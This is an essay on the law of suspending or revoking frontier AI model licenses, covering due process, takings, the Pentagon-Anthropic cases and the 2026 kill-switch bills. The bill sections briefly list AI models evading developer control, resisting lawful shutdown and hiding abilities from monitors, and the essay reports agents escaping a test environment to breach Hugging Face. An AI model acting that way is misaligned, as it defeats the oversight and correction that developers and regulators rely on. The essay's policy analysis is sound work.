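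On the third factor, the expense of a hearing hardly matters, because frontier developers are few compared with the millions of benefit claimants, but delay matters much more. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that a suspension would last 60 days and cost the developer and its customers $10 million a day, or $600 million in all. Letting the developer reply takes five days and lowers the chance of a mistaken suspension from 20 to 10 percent, which saves $60 million on average. If the model's expected harm is $5 million a day, waiting adds $25 million in expected harm and the agency should hear the developer first. If the expected harm is $20 million a day, waiting adds $100 million and the agency should act at once. Courts do not calculate this way, but an agency that pleads urgency is claiming that the harm from waiting outweighs the benefit of hearing the developer first.

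### The second chance in section 558(c)

Congress has added a general rule for federal licenses in section 558(c) of the Administrative Procedure Act. Before suspending or revoking a license, an agency must give the holders written notice of the facts that may justify this and a chance to show that they comply with the law, or to start complying. The Act's definition of a license covers almost any form of federal permission.

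This second chance suits hosted models because developers can often repair them. Anthropic needed less than three weeks to train a classifier against the technique Amazon had found. Under section 558(c), a licensed developer in that position could ordinarily have repaired its model before the agency began proceedings.

The rule does not apply when the violation was willful or when "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise". A loose reading of "public interest" could excuse almost any agency. Even when an agency uses the exception properly, it is freed only from the duty that Congress imposed, and the developer could still argue that the Constitution entitled it to a hearing.

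These protections did not help Anthropic in June, because export law excludes section 558 and most ordinary review. A licensing statute could therefore give developers more procedural protection than they have now, although they would need a license to get it.

### Acting first in an emergency

In 1906 Chicago's health inspectors judged that 47 barrels of poultry in a cold-storage warehouse had gone bad. The company refused to hand them over for destruction, and the city blocked deliveries to the warehouse. In North American Cold Storage v. Chicago (1908), the Supreme Court held that officials could seize and destroy rotten food without holding a hearing first. The owner could sue afterwards and try to prove the food had been sound.

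Mark and Scher argue that uncontrollable AI would be far more dangerous than diseased food, so a court would probably let an agency revoke a developer's license before holding a hearing. They say the agency would still need evidence of an impending emergency. This requirement matters more than the comparison with food, because a possible disaster can be severe without being imminent. Chicago's inspectors could open a barrel and check the food, whereas officials who fear a model may have only a test result and a guess about who will use it.

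The later hearing must also come soon enough to be useful. New York suspended John Barchi, who trained horses for harness racing, for 15 days after one of his horses failed a drug test. In Barry v. Barchi (1979), the Supreme Court allowed the suspension without a prior hearing but ruled against the state because it did not guarantee a prompt hearing afterwards. Barchi could have served the whole suspension before anyone decided whether he deserved it. Restrictions on a developer could easily end before a hearing too, since the controls on Fable 5 lasted only 18 days.

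Congress dealt with this problem in its surface mining law, which the Supreme Court upheld in Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining (1981). An inspector who finds an imminent danger can stop work immediately, but the order expires after 30 days unless the government holds a hearing near the mine. An AI law could set a shorter limit, because a frontier model loses its commercial value much faster than a coal seam.

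Putting these cases together, courts would probably accept arrangements like the following for a licensed model.

| Reason for acting | Before the agency acts | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The developer missed a required audit | Written notice and time to complete the audit | A full hearing if the dispute continues |
| Tests suggest a dangerous ability, but there is no sign of misuse | The test results and several days to reply in writing | A full hearing |
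| Criminals are using the model to attack hospitals | No hearing, and little or no warning | A first hearing within days, then a full one |

### Does a short license make revocation fairer?

Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to specify when a developer's entitlement begins. They think courts are unlikely to recognize one before the model exists, but a developer that has already spent heavily on design might claim one. A statute could prevent this dispute by starting the entitlement when the agency issues a license for a particular model. They also recommend licenses that lapse unless the holder renews them, because a license without an end date creates an indefinite entitlement.

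A fixed term lets the developer know how far ahead it can plan, and it requires the agency to review the evidence again even if nobody has complained. But a refusal to renew does the same damage as a revocation, and under Roth, a developer with no claim to renewal would have no right to a hearing about it. An official who could not prove a danger in the tenth month of a one-year license could wait two months and refuse to renew it. If licenses lasted only three months, the agency would hardly ever need to revoke one.

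Section 558(c) partly closes this gap. If the holder of a license for a continuing activity applies for renewal on time, the old license stays in force until the agency decides, so the agency can't end it by failing to act. But the agency can still refuse renewal for reasons it would have had to prove to end the license during its term, unless Congress limits the grounds for refusal.

A short license term is fair only if the agency must renew the license when the developer meets published conditions, and must explain any refusal and consider the developer's response. Without those rules, the agency could in effect revoke a license by letting it expire. The rules give the developer some of the continuing entitlement that Mark and Scher want to avoid, but renewal seems unfair without them.

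### When must the government pay?

A developer may receive a proper hearing and still lose a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation". This clause plainly applies when officials seize land for a road, but it is harder to apply to regulation because almost every rule makes somebody's property less valuable.

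The leading case is Penn Central v. New York City (1978). Penn Central owned Grand Central Terminal and wanted to build an office tower of more than 50 stories on top of it, but the city had declared the station a landmark and refused permission. The Supreme Court considered how much the refusal cost the company, how far it upset expectations on which the company had invested, and what kind of government action it was. The Court ruled against Penn Central because the company could go on running the station as it always had and the city had not occupied any of its property.

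A license alone seldom supports a claim for compensation. Paul Conti had a permit to catch Atlantic swordfish and used drift gillnets until the government banned them in that fishery. In Conti v. United States (2002), the Federal Circuit appeals court held that the permit was not his property, since he could not sell it or keep other people out of the fishery, and the government could revoke it. He owned his boat and nets, but the court held that the ban had not taken them, because he could still sell them or use them for something else.

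Peanut quotas were more like property. Farmers who held them could sell peanuts for food in the United States at a supported price, and could also sell or lease the quotas. Congress abolished the quotas in 2002 and paid the holders 55 cents per pound over five years. The holders sued for more. In Members of the Peanut Quota Holders Association v. United States (2005), the Federal Circuit agreed that the quotas were property but awarded nothing further, because Congress had never promised to keep the program. Making AI licenses tradable might therefore turn them into property without obliging the government to pay when it ends them.

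A developer has a better claim to its model, which it owns regardless of any license. The strength of that claim depends on what the government does.

If Congress banned the deployment of all models above a certain level of ability, developers would lose revenue but keep their weights. In Andrus v. Allard (1979), the Supreme Court refused compensation to traders who could no longer sell artifacts containing eagle feathers, partly because they could still keep, donate or exhibit them. In a 1992 case about beachfront land, the Court remarked that owners of commercial goods should expect that new rules may make them worthless. The Federal Circuit also denied compensation to the builders of a plant for reprocessing spent nuclear fuel. Officials had encouraged them to build it, but it never opened because President Carter turned against reprocessing over fears of weapons proliferation. Frontier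 developers would find it even harder to claim that they expected no restrictions, because some of their leaders have asked for licensing.

**A suspension of one model.** The developer can argue that it alone is bearing a loss for everybody's benefit. But the loss is temporary, and in Tahoe-Sierra (2002) the Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. A model might lose much more of its value in three months without sales than a building plot would in 32 months without construction, so a long suspension could be a close case. The developer's claim would be much weaker if the model had a real safety fault. Courts generally award compensation only for actions that officials had authority to take, so a developer that proved an order exceeded the agency's powers might get it lifted but recover nothing for the weeks it had lasted.

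A developer has its strongest claim to compensation when the government forces it to disclose its weights, because unpublished weights are trade secrets and publication would permanently destroy their secrecy. Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984) concerned a similar demand. To register a pesticide, Monsanto had to give the government costly safety research, which officials could later disclose or use in judging rivals' products. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property. But Monsanto had no claim for research it submitted after Congress made those terms clear, because it had accepted them in exchange for permission to sell. It could have a claim for research it submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law promised confidentiality.

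An AI agency could rely on *Monsanto* to inspect weights in confidence as a condition of a license. It would have a weaker argument for ordering the developer to publish them. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court limited *Monsanto* and denied that selling ordinary produce, in that case raisins, is a special benefit for which the government can demand property in return. The Court distinguished pesticides because they are hazardous, and a dangerous model is more like a pesticide than like produce. But a developer forced to publish weights would give up the product itself, not just research about it, as the company did in *Monsanto*. Publishing a dangerous model's weights would also make it more dangerous, so the government could hardly defend the condition as a safety measure.

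### What are customers owed?

When officials decided that Town Court, a nursing home in Philadelphia, no longer met the standards for Medicare and Medicaid, six residents asked for a hearing before they had to move. They argued that moving could seriously harm frail people. In O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center (1980), the Supreme Court held that they had no right to a hearing. The law let them choose among approved homes but did not promise that any particular home would stay approved, and the government's action against the home affected them only indirectly.

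The Ohio firm that built its product on a licensed model would be in much the same position. It could choose among licensed models, but if the one it preferred lost its license, the firm could not demand a hearing. The government usually would not owe it compensation either. In Omnia Commercial v. United States (1923), a company had a contract to buy steel at a low price, but the government requisitioned the steelmaker's whole output during the First World War. The Supreme Court refused compensation because the government had taken the steel rather than the company's contract.

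A customer may have a stronger claim if officials act against it by name. If they had removed a hospital from the list of organizations approved for Mythos 5, for example, the removal would have affected the hospital directly, so O'Bannon would not have defeated its claim. But Lutnick had reserved the right to change the list at any time, so the hospital would have struggled to show that it was entitled to stay on it.

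The law ignores customers partly for practical reasons, since an agency cannot hold a hearing for each of a model's millions of users. But customers still deserve more than O'Bannon requires, because a developer may settle with the agency on terms that suit the developer, or give up a model that earns little even though some customers depend on it. Except in emergencies, the agency could invite customers' comments and close a model in stages, stopping new accounts first and giving existing users time to move.

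### Do licenses get more protection in Europe?

European human rights law more readily treats a license as its holder's property. In Tre Traktörer v. Sweden (1989), Swedish authorities had revoked a restaurant company's license to serve alcohol after finding irregularities in its accounts, and the restaurant closed the next day. The European Court of Human Rights held that the economic interests tied to the license were "possessions" under the European Convention on Human Rights, because the business depended on the license.

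The company still received no compensation for the license. The court treated the revocation as a control on the use of property, which a state may impose if it strikes a fair balance between the public interest and the burden on the owner. It found that Sweden's strict alcohol policy justified even this severe measure, but that Sweden had violated the company's right to a fair trial because no court could review the revocation.

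Warning and time to adjust affect this balance. In Fredin v. Sweden (1991), the court upheld the closure of a gravel pit. The owners had invested after Swedish law made their permit revocable, and they had about three years to wind down. In Vékony v. Hungary (2015), the court ruled against Hungary after a shopkeeper lost his tobacco license under a new state monopoly. He received no compensation, and officials refused him a new license without giving reasons. A European state that abruptly banned one company's model and licensed a similar one would risk losing a similar case.

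The convention binds states, not the EU's own institutions, but EU courts also protect property and "legitimate expectations". To rely on such an expectation, a company must show that an authorized body gave it precise, unconditional and consistent assurances. Encouraging remarks at a meeting with officials would not be enough. The Commission can provide a better basis under the AI Act by issuing a formal decision that makes a developer's safety promises binding and declares that there are no further grounds for action. If the Commission later demanded the model's withdrawal on the same facts, the developer could rely on that decision. New evidence of danger would weaken its claim.

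### Revocation as punishment

Officials might also use their power over a company to punish it. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 raised suspicions of this, although the company stood to lose government business, not permission to sell its models to the public.

According to the Northern District of California in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the dispute began on February 24, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop its contractual bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Otherwise, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke a wartime production law to make it supply Claude without the bans. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor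 could do any business with the company. Formal designations under two statutes followed on March 3, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in the California case. Under the "stigma-plus" doctrine, a company has a protected liberty interest when the government damages its reputation and also removes a legal right, in this case the right to compete for government work. Lin therefore did not need to decide whether Anthropic's contracts were property. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

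Lin then applied the rest of the Mathews test. A Pentagon memorandum, the only analysis behind the designation, warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic had no access to the models once the Pentagon had installed them, and that the Pentagon tested each new model before installing it. Anthropic could have corrected the mistake if officials had shown it the memorandum. Officials had no urgent reason to withhold it, since the Pentagon itself decided when to install a new model.

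Lin also relied on a decision in favor of Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. The D.C. Circuit (2026) had held that the Pentagon must show Hesai the unclassified evidence and let it respond before finalizing the listing.

The Northern District of California also found unlawful retaliation. Officials wrote the memorandum one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The day after the designation became final, the official who wrote it told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract. Judge Lin permanently blocked the measures in her case but left the Pentagon free to end its contracts lawfully.

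A month later, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The statute behind this designation covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, whereas the one in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary". According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that its motive did not matter. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the statute to require malicious intent, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains.

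The majority also excused the Pentagon for skipping the notice the statute requires. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the judges considered the error harmless and thought Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public advocacy, had prompted the order. If so, a hearing might have changed little, because Anthropic had openly refused the term. But if the Pentagon feared technical interference, a hearing could have exposed the mistake Lin found. The same court had refused to call a similar error harmless in Hesai's case. According to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026), the government argued that Anthropic's two cases differed partly because it had offered Anthropic a process after this designation.

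Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the Pentagon faces when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy another model, but it does not justify ordering contractors not to deal with Anthropic on unrelated work. The government conceded in the California case that no statute authorized that order.

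The dispute also shows why a hearing may not protect a company enough if the official who wants to punish it also decides its case. Mark and Scher point to another safeguard in Village of Willowbrook v. Olech (2000). A village demanded a 33-foot strip of Grace Olech's land before it would connect her to the water supply, but asked her neighbors for only 15 feet. The Supreme Court held that she could sue for unequal treatment without belonging to a disfavored group. Mark and Scher therefore advise AI regulators to document each developer's violations, so that they can justify treating one more harshly than another. Those records would also help a judge notice when an agency had punished one developer for something it tolerated in others.

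Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argued that the ruling exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

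The latest reports, from late November, show no decision on that request, so it appears that in December 2026 Lin's injunction blocks one designation while the other remains in force. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government needed to win only once to put contractors that rely on Anthropic's models at risk.

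## How would the bills of 2026 suspend a model?

When the Commerce Department cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it used an export law that Congress had not written for AI models. Four later proposals would give the government an express power to stop a frontier model. Under all four, a developer could still release a model without a license, but an official or a judge could then order the developer to withdraw it.

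The most detailed bill is the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Section 8 would let the commerce secretary suspend a model in an emergency. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would give the secretary of homeland security a similar power. In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have negotiated over a bill but published no text, according to Stan. Anthropic has also shown lawmakers its own draft bill, which Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* described in October.

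| Question | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Senate draft, as reported | Anthropic's draft, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model? | The commerce secretary | The homeland security secretary | The government, though negotiators had not settled how much power it would have | A federal judge in Washington, if the Commerce Department asks |
| On what ground? | An imminent risk of catastrophe | An incident that has already occurred | The model is unsafe | An imminent risk of catastrophe, from fewer causes |
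| Does the developer get a hearing first? | Yes, unless the danger is too urgent | No | Not reported | Not reported |
| How long does the order last? | Up to 45 days, then 90 days at a time | No fixed limit | Not reported | Not reported |
| When can a court review it? | After a final order | Any time in the first 60 days | After the government blocks a model | Before the suspension begins |

### What must officials find?

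The FRONTIER Act covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It sorts these companies into three tiers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. All of them must publish a report when they release a new model. A company that has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years must also publish a safety framework and hire an auditor for a yearly audit. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must keep an independent evaluator as well. The Commerce Department would license these evaluators, but not the models they examine.

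The emergency power applies to every tier, so a company can't avoid it by being small. A company that needs little compute might avoid it, because the Act covers only models above a compute threshold, which officials could raise but not lower. A model trained with as little compute as DeepSeek's R1 would stay outside the Act however dangerous it was.

Before issuing a final order, the secretary must find an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also have one of these causes:

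- the model helps someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, in a way that is not publicly available
- the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- the model evades the control of its developer or user

Under the bill, a catastrophic risk is imminent if it is "present or impending". A risk can be present years before any harm occurs, so on a literal reading the secretary could suspend a model that might someday help build a weapon. A court might read "imminent" more strictly.

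The definition would also have complicated Anthropic's defense of Fable 5, which was that rival models could find the same software flaws. The bill disregards information that people can get elsewhere, but not if the only other sources are general-purpose AI models. Anthropic could have argued instead that help from a rival's public model is "publicly available", so Fable 5 added no further help.

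The secretary must explain the finding in writing. If the department has published relevant testing methods, it must apply them to the model before making the finding. This requirement gives the department a reason not to publish any methods. The secretary must also consult a new under secretary for AI security, but can overrule that official.

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the secretary of homeland security act only after certain incidents. An incident qualifies if a model resisted a lawful shutdown, hid its abilities or actions from a monitoring system, or pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage also qualifies. A hospital's AI system that disregarded an instruction could qualify even if no patient was harmed, although the secretary's response would have to be proportionate.

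A model that could help a terrorist make a virus would not meet the bill's test until people had died or the damage was very large. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a broader power than the bill contains, covering systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The flaw in Fable 5 would probably not have met the test, because officials were worried about what attackers might do with it.

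Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that agents built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) points out that the bill might not have covered that breach. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, and the breach began in a test of an unreleased OpenAI model. The government could reply that the bill describes testing as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. The printed text is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, so its drafters probably did not have the breach in mind.

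Anthropic's draft uses the same casualty and damage figures as the FRONTIER Act. The danger must reportedly come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control, which leaves out chemical and nuclear weapons. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents the leading developers have disclosed caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The government could still use the power, because it would have to show a risk of such harm rather than a past loss.

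The Senate negotiators have discussed a duty of care that would require developers to design their models with the aim of preventing catastrophes. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps. If the power to block a model depended on that proof, a careful developer could keep selling a model that was still dangerous.

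### How long could a suspension last?

Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary can start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgment that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Before issuing the order, the secretary must give the developer notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to respond. If the secretary decides there is no time for this, the secretary can issue the order first, with a written explanation of the urgency, but must then promptly give the developer a chance to fix the problem.

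A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. If the developer takes all the time allowed to request a hearing, and the secretary takes all the time allowed to decide, the timeline is as follows.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer receives the provisional order |
| 10 | The developer asks for a hearing on the last possible day |
| 40 | The secretary must have held the hearing and decided |
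| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless the secretary has issued a final order |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the secretary renews it |

A developer that asked on day 0 would get a decision by day 30. The provisional order would lapse seven days after the decision, by day 37 at the latest. If the secretary never decided, the order would still lapse on day 45, and the secretary could not issue a final order in the meantime. The secretary also could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

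The Act would permit a much longer suspension than the June controls on Anthropic's models, which lasted 18 days. But the June order had no end date, and Anthropic got its models back only when the department agreed. Under the Act, the secretary must state in each order the conditions for lifting it and any repair that would remove the danger. The secretary must lift the order once those conditions are met or the danger is no longer imminent, and must respond within 14 days when a developer asks for it to be lifted.

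A final order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time. This requirement is a real safeguard if the secretary retests the model, but a much weaker one if the department has published no methods and just repeats its earlier reasons.

The AI Kill Switch Act would give the developer 48 hours to ask the homeland security secretary to reconsider, and the secretary five days to answer. If the secretary did not answer, the request would be denied. The developer would know within about a week whether it had to go to court, but its model could stay off indefinitely because the order has no expiry date. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would lapse if officials did nothing.

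The AI Kill Switch Act would treat customers slightly better. A developer that receives an order must tell users, as far as practicable, how it affects them. When writing rules on shutdown, the department must also consider whether developers should be able to move users to a backup system or an earlier model. The FRONTIER Act requires the secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones, so a firm might have to find out from its supplier why a model had become unavailable. Neither section 8 nor the AI Kill Switch Act provides compensation for a mistaken suspension.

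### What would an order cover?

An order under section 8 can stop a developer from training a model or using it internally, as well as from offering it to customers. This closes the gap in the 2024 Senate bill, which did not apply to a model until someone outside the company had access to it.

The order may also be narrower, restricting a model only for certain users or purposes, or only while it lacks a particular safeguard. A narrow order would disrupt customers less than a complete shutdown, but it could also let the secretary choose who may use the model. In June, Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 back only for organizations on a list, and a commerce secretary could do the same under section 8. By renewing such an order every 90 days, the secretary could in effect run a licensing system for a single model that Congress had not created.

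Unless the secretary decides otherwise, an order would also apply to versions made by altering the model's weights and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. This would prevent developers from escaping an order by slightly changing a model and renaming it.

Open-weight models are harder to suspend. Section 8 binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows about the order and acts together with them, such as a cloud company that hosts the model for the developer. An unrelated company that had already downloaded the weights and was running its own copy could probably continue, because it is not acting together with the developer.

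### When could a developer go to court?

The hearing under section 8 takes place inside the Commerce Department, before the secretary or an officer the secretary chooses. The secretary must give the developer all the information behind the order and has the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill does not define this phrase, but federal contracting rules define it as enough evidence to support a reasonable belief, which is a low standard for shutting down a company's main product.

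Courts generally cannot review a provisional order until the secretary has replaced it with a final one. If the secretary lifts the provisional order or lets it lapse, a court might never decide whether it was lawful. The June controls could have begun and ended within this stage, since they lasted almost four weeks less than a provisional order can. Congress would at least receive a copy of the order within three days.

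The bill makes an exception for claims that section 8, or the secretary's authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. This may not help a developer that accepts the law but thinks officials are using it to punish the company for its opinions. Judges are reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims, so a judge might hear the case anyway.

After a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within 10 days. The judge can overturn the order only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The judge would therefore assess whether the secretary had considered the evidence and reached a defensible conclusion, not whether the judge would have reached the same conclusion.

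The order stays in force in the meantime. Judges can ordinarily pause a government action if the challenger will probably win and would suffer irreparable harm by waiting. But under section 8, the judge would have to decide that the order was unlawful before pausing it. That is hard to decide quickly in a technical case, and the first 90 days might run out before the judge finished.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a developer could appeal directly to the D.C. Circuit appeals court without waiting for a final order. The bill does not specify how closely the judges should review the secretary's decision.

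### Could officials still use export law?

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. If officials restricted a model on that ground under another law, the developer could ask a court to block the restriction.

This clause might not have prevented the June order. Lutnick wrote that he feared foreign military intelligence services would use Anthropic's models, and a future secretary could call that an espionage problem rather than a catastrophic risk. Officials would then have more freedom when their safety case was weaker, because export law has no 45-day limit and requires no hearing. The developer could reply that the clause applies whenever imminent catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the reason, whatever other reasons officials give in their letter.

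Anthropic's draft is stricter. As Reuters describes it, only the Commerce Department could seek to suspend a model, and it would have to ask a judge. That would probably have blocked the June order, which Anthropic itself received. The AI Kill Switch Act has no such clause, so Homeland Security could lift an order while Commerce kept the same model off the market under export law.

None of these clauses would do much about informal pressure. When OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 at the White House's request, it received no order that a court could set aside.

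### Should a judge decide first?

In Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), Lieu argues that the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down AI systems that go rogue. An agent that has escaped its developer could copy itself or attack other companies within hours. Federal agencies have technical staff and classified intelligence, while a judge would have to learn the subject from the two sides in the case. If an unsure judge refused to act, the harm might be irreversible.

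Going to a judge can be quick, however. Federal judges can already issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side, when waiting would cause irreparable harm. Such an order normally lasts up to 14 days and can be extended. The department would lose little time if Anthropic's draft allowed such orders, but a dangerous model could remain available for weeks if the draft required a full trial of the test results first.

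The main argument for a judge is independence from the department. Under section 8, the secretary would issue the order, choose the hearing officer and decide whether the order should continue. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows the risk, since officials announced the penalty before they wrote the analysis meant to justify it. A department that has to persuade a judge must have its evidence ready before it acts.

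Judges may also defer to the government, particularly on national security. In an emergency request, the judge would usually see only the government's evidence, and few judges would want to be responsible for an attack they could have prevented. Prior approval would therefore be most useful against orders that lack serious evidence, and less useful when experts disagree about a model.

Urgency can justify letting the secretary act alone for a few days, but it is a poor reason for keeping the courts out for six weeks. Congress could let the secretary suspend a model for perhaps three days and require a judge's approval to continue. Something like this may even be necessary if courts treat a suspension as a restraint on speech, because the Freedman rule requires the government to go to court promptly. Three days would be enough to stop an attack in progress, but the department would have to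 work quickly to prepare a case based on new tests.

### Where do the bills stand?

Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act began in July as H.R. 9925, with five cosponsors from both parties (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan has since been rewriting it and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report summarized in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The July version would stop states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, while Trahan's new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. She published an outline on November 19 but had not released a new text a week later, so section 8 could still change.

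The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, was in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If it doesn't, both House bills will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Lieu will be better placed to promote his because he becomes chair of the House Democratic caucus in January.

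The Senate talks had stalled by late September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). After the election, Cruz said he hoped the two parties would agree on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Anthropic's proposal was still an early, private draft in November.

Democrats will control both chambers from January, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus on which ideas a final bill should contain. They will have 56 Senate seats, so they will also need at least four Republican votes to reach the 60 that end a filibuster. President Trump has resisted measures that might hold the industry back, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and up to 290 in the House, where Lau and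 colleagues count at least 259 Democrats.

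## Does the power to revoke make investment and use unstable?

If officials can stop a model from being used, they can also wipe out much of the value of a company's investment in it. Investors who expect this may refuse to fund new models, and customers may avoid depending on them. Some of this caution is useful because it discourages investment in models that are likely to cause a disaster. But it is difficult to discourage reckless projects without also discouraging careful ones.

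### What is a revocable right worth?

Suppose a license earns its holder π dollars a year, and investors discount future income at a yearly rate of r. A license that could never end would be worth π/r. Now suppose the government revokes such licenses at a yearly rate of λ, so that when λ is 10 percent a license lasts ten years on average. Each year the holder can expect to lose λ times the license's value. This has the same effect as a higher discount rate, and the license is worth

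V = π / (r + λ)

If the government pays the holder a share c of the license's value on revoking it, only the remaining share is at risk:

V = π / (r + λ(1 − c))

The table applies these formulas to a license that earns $100 million a year, with a discount rate of 10 percent.

| Yearly revocation rate | No compensation | Half the value | Full value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 million | $1,000 million | $1,000 million |
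| 10% | $500 million | $667 million | $1,000 million |
| 30% | $250 million | $400 million | $1,000 million |

Without compensation, a 10 percent revocation rate halves the license's value. A company that would have spent $700 million to develop and license a model would now drop the project. Full compensation removes the effect, however often the government revokes licenses.

The formulas use a fixed revocation rate, but a developer can lower part of it. Suppose a developer faces a 20 percent yearly rate of losing its license because its model is unsafe, and a further rate of losing it for arbitrary reasons, such as an official's grudge. It can cut the 20 percent to 5 percent by spending $20 million a year on safety, but it can't reduce the arbitrary risk.

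| Compensation | Arbitrary revocation rate | Value without safety spending | Value with safety spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | $250 million | $320 million |
| None | 60% | $111 million | $107 million |
| Full, for every revocation | Any | $1,000 million | $800 million |
| Full, for arbitrary revocation only | Any | $333 million | $533 million |

Safety spending pays for itself when the risk of arbitrary revocation is low, but not when that risk is 60 percent, because the developer will probably lose the license soon however careful it is. Arbitrary revocation therefore discourages safety spending as well as investment. Compensating developers for every revocation also removes the reward for safety, since a developer gets its money back even when its own model was the problem. The incentive to spend on safety is strongest when the government compensates developers only for arbitrary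 revocations.

### Should the government pay when it revokes?

The best-known argument against compensation comes from *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986) by Louis Kaplow, an economist at Harvard Law School. Adler's *Legal Transitions* credits this article with overturning the conventional view that people who lose from a change in the law should usually get some relief. Kaplow's *Transition Policy* (2003) explains the argument by comparing legal change to flooding. If the government pays for flood damage, people build too much on flood plains. Similarly, a company that expects compensation for a ban will invest too much in products that may turn out to be harmful.

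Kaplow accepts that uncompensated bans are risky for companies, but he thinks markets handle such risks better than governments do. A company can buy insurance or spread its losses over many shareholders. An investor who holds shares in several AI developers loses less when one of them has to stop selling, because the others may gain its customers. Kaplow notes that insurers struggle when a firm knows more than they do about the hidden dangers of its product. Frontier developers usually do know more, so insurance would work less well for them.

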